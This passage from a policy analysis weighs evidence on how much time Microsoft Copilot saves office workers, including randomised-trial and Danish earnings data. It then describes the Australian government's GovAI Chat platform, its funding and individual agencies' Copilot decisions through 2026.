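All of these trials have trouble separating Copilot's effect from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Random assignment addresses this because chance decides who gets a licence, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms recruited the participants, randomly assigned Copilot to half of them and agreed to keep the groups unchanged for six months.

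The researchers used activity logs from Microsoft's products rather than estimates. The logs recorded how long people spent reading and writing emails, attending Teams meetings and working in Word. The researchers also had logs from before the experiment, so they could compare changes in each person's habits.

Microsoft was heavily involved in the study, which is a reason for some caution. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft Research (the fourth, Christopher Stanton, is at Harvard Business School), and the company's marketing team recruited the firms. But random assignment and automatic logs leave less room for wishful thinking than a survey does, and the paper includes several results that wouldn't help Microsoft sell Copilot.

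| Hours per week | Before the experiment | Effect of receiving a licence | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in Outlook | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Work in Word | 1.6 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

The licence column averages over everyone assigned a licence, including the 10% who never used Copilot. Its figure of 1.3 hours for email is about 15 minutes per working day. The last column gives an estimate for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access. Its figure of 3.6 hours is about 43 minutes per working day.

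The researchers got the 3.6-hour figure by, in effect, dividing the 1.3-hour average by the share of workers whom a licence turned into regular users. That share was around 36% (1.29 ÷ 3.56). The calculation assumes that all of the saving came from regular users. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour average does not depend on this assumption.

Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same amount of email work in less time. The logs do not record whether their replies were as good or what they did with the extra time.

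Participants used Copilot in Teams more than in any other application, yet they spent no less time in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The median worker had only one close colleague with a licence, which left few people to coordinate with.

The average may also hide opposite changes at different firms. An earlier Microsoft report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered 56 of the firms. Meeting time fell significantly at some of them and rose significantly at just as many. The report suggests that better summaries may encourage people to move more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings.

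Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, but this measures the days from start to finish, not hours of work. There was no clear change in the time taken to finish documents written alone, or in the number of documents people completed.

The firms in the randomised experiment had chosen to be early adopters and may have picked staff who were well suited to Copilot, so other workers might save less. The share of licence holders using Copilot in a given week fell from a peak of 55% at the start to about 37% in the last two months.

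### Earnings and working hours in Denmark

Large time savings might eventually change office workers' hours or pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such effects in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including office clerks, accountants and software developers. The study covers all AI chatbots, of which ChatGPT was the most common, so it is not a test of Copilot.

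The researchers compared how the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users changed after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Comparing changes matters because users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and that whole gap existed before ChatGPT. After the launch, the two groups' earnings and hours changed in much the same way. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction by December 2024.

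The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily, and even for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. This may be because they overestimated their savings or because they filled the time with other work, as 85% of users reported doing. Chatbots also created work. In workplaces with no chatbot policy, software or training, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of the technology, and the share was roughly twice as high in workplaces that promoted it. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

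Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not reduced their total hours compared with workplaces that did not encourage them. Chatbots may still save time, since people who work faster can keep the same hours and salary. But the evidence suggests that self-reported time savings do not quickly reduce the wage bill.

In an earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that users saved an average of 3% of their time, or about 13 minutes a day in a 37-hour week. Users reported these savings themselves, so surveys do not always produce large estimates.

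### Why the estimates differ

The studies count different things, so their figures do not belong on a single scale:

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA evaluation | About an hour a day | Each of three tasks, among people who do them | Survey |
| Government Digital Service | 26 minutes a day | All tasks together | Survey |
| DWP | 10 to 19 minutes a day | Average of eight tasks | Surveys of users and non-users |
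| Department for Business and Trade | From −0.6 to 1.3 hours | One use of Copilot, depending on the task | Diaries |
| Dillon and colleagues | 1.3 hours a week | Email, for everyone assigned a licence | Random assignment and activity logs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No detectable change | Earnings and recorded working hours | Survey linked to official records |

Surveys can cover any kind of work, including reading on paper or thinking about a problem, but they rely on workers' guesses from memory. Activity logs measure time in an application precisely but miss everything else. If a worker asks Copilot's chat window a question instead of searching old emails in Outlook, Outlook time falls by more than the worker has saved, because using the chat also takes time.

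The result depends just as much on which people are counted. In the randomised experiment, the email saving for regular users was almost three times the average for everyone assigned a licence. An agency that pays for every licence needs the lower figure, but the higher one may be more useful to an employee who expects to use Copilot every week.

Studies of single tasks also tend to find bigger time savings than studies of whole jobs. In the laboratory, researchers usually choose tasks that suit the tool, whereas employees have to find out for themselves which parts of their job it can help with.

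The effect of the software's age is harder to assess. Copilot ran on an older model for most of the Australian trial and much of the randomised experiment. The UK trials came later, but the cross-government survey produced a lower figure than the Australian one, so differences in the questions probably affected the figures more than any improvement in the software did.

More recent evidence is consistent with growing benefits but does not measure time saved. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two rounds of a survey of Copilot users in research and administrative jobs. Researchers rated Copilot as significantly more useful in the second round. Administrative staff rated it positively both times, with no significant increase. The increase among researchers may be due to better software or simply to practice.

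Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so Copilot may well save more time now than it did in these trials. Free chatbots have improved too, and none of these studies shows whether the paid licence now saves more time than they do.

### What this means for the Australian hour

Saving an hour a day is plausible for some people. Nearly a third of the DWP's users reported saving more than that, as did 19% of workers in the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied the chatbots and trained staff to use them. But the stronger studies give little support for the claim that people with a licence save an hour a day on average.

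The activity logs also show that, before the randomised experiment, participants who regularly used Word spent only 1.6 hours a week in it. Even if Copilot had done all their drafting there, they could not have saved an hour a day. Policy officers probably write more than the average office worker, but they also cannot save more time on a task than they used to spend on it. The Australian survey did not ask how long people spent on each task.

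The evidence from the logs is strongest for email, which was one of the Australian trial's disappointments. Many participants lacked the version of Outlook that Copilot needed, so the trial may have missed a benefit that agencies could get today.

If it did, the case for the licence is stronger than the doubts about the hour suggest. A saving of 1.3 hours (77 minutes) a week is more than six times the 12 or so minutes that would cover the licence for an APS 6 employee in 2026. It is also more than the 59 minutes per licence holder in the illustration that counts training, checking, idle licences and lost time. But the workers in the experiment had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email, and public servants who spend less would have less to gain. An agency could test this by giving licences to a random half of the staff who apply and comparing the two groups' time in Outlook.

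## What has the Australian government done with Copilot since the trial?

The government still uses Copilot but has not made it the standard tool for the whole public service. Each agency decides whether to buy licences. iTnews counted about 29,000 licences in August 2026, roughly four to five times the number in the trial. The Department of Finance has also been building an alternative, GovAI Chat, which was still on trial in late November 2026.

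### A government platform

The DTA did not recommend for or against buying Copilot, which left the choice to agencies. The government had already started work on its own AI platform, GovAI, when the DTA published the evaluation. According to the Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026), a brief for a Senate hearing, the finance minister agreed to a limited pilot on 23 April 2024, more than two months before the Copilot trial ended. The trial's results therefore cannot have been the original reason for building GovAI. Fifty agencies took part in a closed trial of the platform from January to July 2025, and an open trial followed.

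On 12 November 2025 the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, launched the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service (APS AI Plan). In *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push*, Shteyman quoted Gallagher's goal of giving every public servant secure generative AI on their own computer. Gallagher also wanted a platform that "avoids vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on one supplier. Some participants in the 2024 trial had feared this with Copilot.

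The government funded the plan with A$225.2 million over four years. The May edition of the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), another Senate brief, divides the money as follows:

| Purpose | Agencies | A$ million |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI platform and GovAI Chat | Finance and the DTA | 166.4 |
| A central team to speed up the use of AI | Finance | 28.9 |
| Training and workforce planning | Australian Public Service Commission and the DTA | 22.1 |
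| Governance, including a committee to advise on high-risk uses | DTA | 7.7 |

Almost three-quarters of the money is for GovAI, but Finance could not spend all of it straight away. Its February brief on GovAI gives a slightly lower total of A$166.1 million, of which A$28.2 million pays for the platform's foundations and the GovAI Chat trial. The other A$137.9 million would pay for an expansion from November 2026 to June 2028. The government put that money in the Contingency Reserve, a part of the budget for spending it has not yet released to agencies. To get it, Finance has to present a business case that shows value for money.

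A convincing business case for GovAI Chat would have to show what it adds to the tools that agencies already have. That could be difficult, because A$166.1 million would buy about 100,000 Copilot licences for three years at Microsoft's advertised price. The comparison is rough, since GovAI also gives agencies training and a place to build their own AI software.

### Training, jobs and unions

The plan also requires agencies to train all their staff in responsible AI use by December 2026, in line with the DTA's emphasis on training after the trial. More than 19,000 public servants completed the central course between July 2025 and March 2026. Agencies also had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, a senior leader who promotes the use of AI. Appointments were slow at first. By 22 May 2026, 37 of the 104 agencies with a 30 June deadline had told Finance that they had appointed one.

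The plan requires agencies to consult staff and unions about AI. According to the February edition of the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), the government has "no intention of using AI to remove jobs". But it expects jobs to change, since part of the A$22.1 million is for helping agencies manage changes in job design, skills and mobility.

In May 2026 the Australian Public Service Commission was still discussing with agencies a circular on how to consult staff about AI. Enterprise agreements already require agencies to consult, and the circular is meant to help them apply that requirement to AI. Consultation gives unions a formal opportunity to raise the concerns about clerical jobs that came up in the Copilot trial. It does not by itself protect those jobs, because agencies can still go ahead with changes that staff oppose.

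### How GovAI Chat works

GovAI Chat gives public servants access to several companies' language models through one government app. GovAI names Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral as examples, from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI and the French company Mistral. A typical use goes roughly like this:

1. A public servant whose agency has joined the trial opens the app on a government-managed device.
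2. They choose a model, and can compare it with others.
3. They write a prompt or take one from a shared library of prompts for public service work.
4. The model processes the request in Australia. Its answer can draw on government websites and others that GovAI treats as trusted.
5. The user checks the answer before using it in official work.

GovAI's description suggests that GovAI Chat uses existing commercial models that look up material on selected websites when they answer, although Shteyman reported that it would be "trained on government data". A model that looks up a policy can use the new version the day the policy changes, whereas one that learned the old version in training would need retraining or a search to find the new one. A model can still misread what it looks up.

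The app also keeps audit logs, which record activity so that officials can examine it later. If a false statement reaches a minister, for example, officials could check the log to help establish whether it came from the model or from a later edit, though the log would not have prevented the error.

Choosing between models makes the government less dependent on any one of them. If a company raises its prices or another releases a better model, Finance can change what the app offers while staff keep using the same screen. GovAI's "model brokerage" follows the same idea. It connects agencies' own software to approved models, so each agency does not have to negotiate with every supplier. In 2026 iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* reported that the range of models had grown considerably.

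GovAI Chat is closer to Copilot Chat than to the paid version of Copilot, which can draw on an agency's internal data. GovAI does not list that ability among its app's features. A public servant could use GovAI Chat to summarise a published report, but would need paid Copilot or an ordinary search to find what a colleague promised in an email last month. GovAI Chat can therefore replace some of what agencies buy from Microsoft, mainly general drafting, summarising and research, but not the features that depend on internal data.

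### The two GovAI Chat trials

The Department of Finance began the first ("alpha") trial of GovAI Chat on 28 April 2026, for up to 5,000 people. In *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*, the department invited staff to try the app for drafting briefs and emails, summarising long documents and generating policy options. The trial ended on 30 June, but participants could keep using the app until their agency moved to the next version.

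The second, "beta" trial was due to start on 27 July, and Finance had planned for up to 20,000 participants. GovAI's launch notice lists new models, better web search, better handling of large documents and sign-on through agencies' own systems. The app remained free to use.

In April, GovAI said that beta participants would be able to use the app for information classified up to PROTECTED, which covers material whose exposure could damage the national interest, organisations or individuals. Finance had expected to complete the security accreditation for PROTECTED information between July and September. In late November, however, GovAI was still limiting users to public information and OFFICIAL information, the level for routine government work. They could not enter material marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive, one step above.

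This restriction limits how much time the app can save. A policy officer might spend an hour a day on summaries, but if most of the documents are sensitive, the app can help with only a small part of that work. The results of the beta trial will depend partly on which agencies and jobs take part, and may not be a good guide to how much time the app would save staff who mainly handle sensitive material.

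GovAI had reported no results on time saved by the end of November 2026. Finance had planned to evaluate user feedback, system performance and security after the alpha trial. GovAI asks beta participants to spend an hour a week using the app for their normal tasks, answering short surveys and reporting problems. They can also join focus groups. GovAI does not mention a comparison group or timed tasks, so any figure for time saved may again be self-reported. Staff could express interest in joining, which creates the same risk of selection bias as in the Copilot trial.

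Finance's May brief also lists a completed answer to a parliamentary question about "Productivity Gains" (number F295), dated 29 January 2026, but gives no figures from it. The answer cannot have contained results from GovAI Chat, because public servants started testing it three months later.

Shteyman reported in November 2025 that the government expected to roll out GovAI Chat by the end of 2026. A month before the end of 2026, staff could still use it only if their agency had joined the beta. The February brief had already set a slower timetable, with the expansion running to mid-2028.

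### Agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft

While the government was building its own app, Tim Ayres, the industry minister, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 and Microsoft on 23 April. Both cover collaboration on "AI opportunities" and, according to the Department of Finance, include provisions that support the APS AI Plan.

Agencies buy Copilot licences under the five-year purchasing agreement, not the Microsoft memorandum, so the memorandum does not show how many they have bought or how well Copilot works. Together the deals show that the government is not trying to replace Microsoft. It still buys Microsoft's office software, and according to iTnews, GovAI runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Offering several models makes the government less dependent on any one of them, but moving GovAI to another company's cloud could still be difficult.

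### What agencies decided about Copilot

Agencies have to publish a statement about how they use AI. Two websites, ANU Cybernetics and APS AI Tracker, follow changes to these statements. An AI model writes APS AI Tracker's summaries.

The Treasury's own evaluation of Copilot was among the least enthusiastic, and in its February 2025 statement the department made Copilot available only to people who had been in the trial. ANU Cybernetics' *Treasury* shows that a year later the department had replaced this with an endorsement of both Copilot and Copilot Chat for staff use, which it kept in its update of 3 June 2026. Staff must complete internal training first, and the endorsement does not mean that everyone has a paid licence. The department gives no new measurements to explain its decision.

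The Australian Electoral Commission was more cautious. By the end of July 2026 it had finished its Copilot trial and let the participants keep the tool, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Electoral Commission*. All its staff had Copilot Chat, and a selected group was trying GovAI Chat. In February the commission said the Copilot trial was speeding up high-volume manual tasks, but it removed that statement in October without giving a reason. The deletion is therefore not evidence that Copilot failed to save time.

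The Department of Veterans' Affairs did not initially take part in the 2024 Copilot trial but started its own "small-scale" trial in 2025, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. The department still described the paid Copilot licence as being on trial in February 2026, but by 30 October it had moved the licence to its list of tools in use, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. That list, in the department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, also includes Copilot Chat and the beta version of GovAI Chat. GovAI Chat was still on trial, so being listed does not mean that a tool is finished or that all staff have it.

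Other agencies made a range of choices:

- The DTA kept Copilot for its own staff after the trial, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI transparency statement* of December 2025.
- The health department gave all staff Copilot Chat and was introducing paid licences in phases in early 2026. ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Health, Disability and Ageing* shows that it allows both tools only for approved uses.
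- The education department had made Copilot Chat available to all staff by April 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*.
- The Australian Digital Health Agency was extending its Copilot trial, according to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency*.
- The climate change department started with about 100 of its 5,790 staff, or fewer than 2%, as reported in iTnews' *Department of Climate Change dips toes into Microsoft Copilot*.
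- The Department of Social Services named Copilot Chat, a GovAI tool and a version of Copilot on GovTEAMS, the government's shared collaboration service. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* dates that list to January 2026.

Several of these agencies offer the free chatbot to everyone and the paid licence to fewer people. That is a sensible way to limit the cost if the benefit varies as much between users as the trials suggest. It also fits the Treasury evaluators' advice to give licences first to staff likely to benefit.

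However, these decisions are weak evidence that Copilot saves time. An agency may keep Copilot because staff like it, other departments have it or the agency already uses Microsoft's software. Agencies publish the statements to disclose how they use AI, and do not need to prove that it works. The DTA writes in its own statement that Copilot lets staff "make more informed decisions" and spend less time on manual processes, but its 2024 evaluation did not measure the quality of anyone's decisions.

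### From suggestions to agents

In the 2024 trial, Copilot mostly produced something for the user to act on. It could suggest a spreadsheet formula, for example, but the user usually had to enter it.

Microsoft has since added agents to Copilot, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In 2025 it introduced Researcher, which gathers material from the web and the user's work files and writes a report, and Analyst, which analyses data by writing and running code. Later that year it announced Agent Mode for Word and Excel. If a user asks an agent in Excel to compare spending across regions, it can set up the sheet, enter the formulas, make a chart and revise its work if something goes wrong.

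Public servants cannot necessarily use every feature Microsoft offers. In October 2026 the Electoral Commission stated that approving an AI tool does not approve all its features, and that it assesses each use separately. In May the DTA was preparing an addition to its technical standard for AI, with extra controls for autonomous agents. One agency can therefore let AI agents work on internal files while another with the same licence limits staff to drafting and summaries. A new evaluation would need to record which features each agency had switched on.

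### Why the 2024 figures do not carry over

The true saving from Copilot may be larger now than in 2024. The models are better, users have had longer to learn which tasks suit Copilot, and agents can do work that it could not do during the trial.

But a more capable tool may not save more time, because longer tasks can take longer to check. As an invented example, suppose a briefing takes three hours to write. The 2024 version of Copilot might have saved an hour of writing and needed 20 minutes of checking, a net saving of 40 minutes. An agent that writes the whole briefing might save two and a half hours of writing. If checking its sources and correcting its reasoning takes an hour, the net saving is 90 minutes. If checking and correcting take two hours and 15 minutes, the net saving is only 15 minutes. To know whether agents help, a government trial would have to measure both the writing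 time saved and the time spent on checking and correction.

Many public servants now have Copilot Chat, and some have GovAI Chat, so a paid licence could save little time beyond what these tools save, even if the total saving has grown.

The users are also changing. A wider rollout will probably reach people who are less interested than the trial's volunteers, which would lower the average gain. If agencies instead take licences away from people who rarely use them, the average could rise even if the software doesn't improve.

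Better software also can't make the old estimate correct. If the real saving in 2024 was 20 minutes a day and has since doubled, it is now 40 minutes, which is still less than the hour that participants reported. If it has tripled, it is now an hour, but the survey's estimate would still have been too high for 2024.

Agencies could get a better answer from rollouts they are already planning. The health department, for example, is issuing paid licences in phases, and its staff already have Copilot Chat. If it chose the order at random and recorded how long similar tasks took in each group, the staff still waiting would show how much time people save with the free tool alone.
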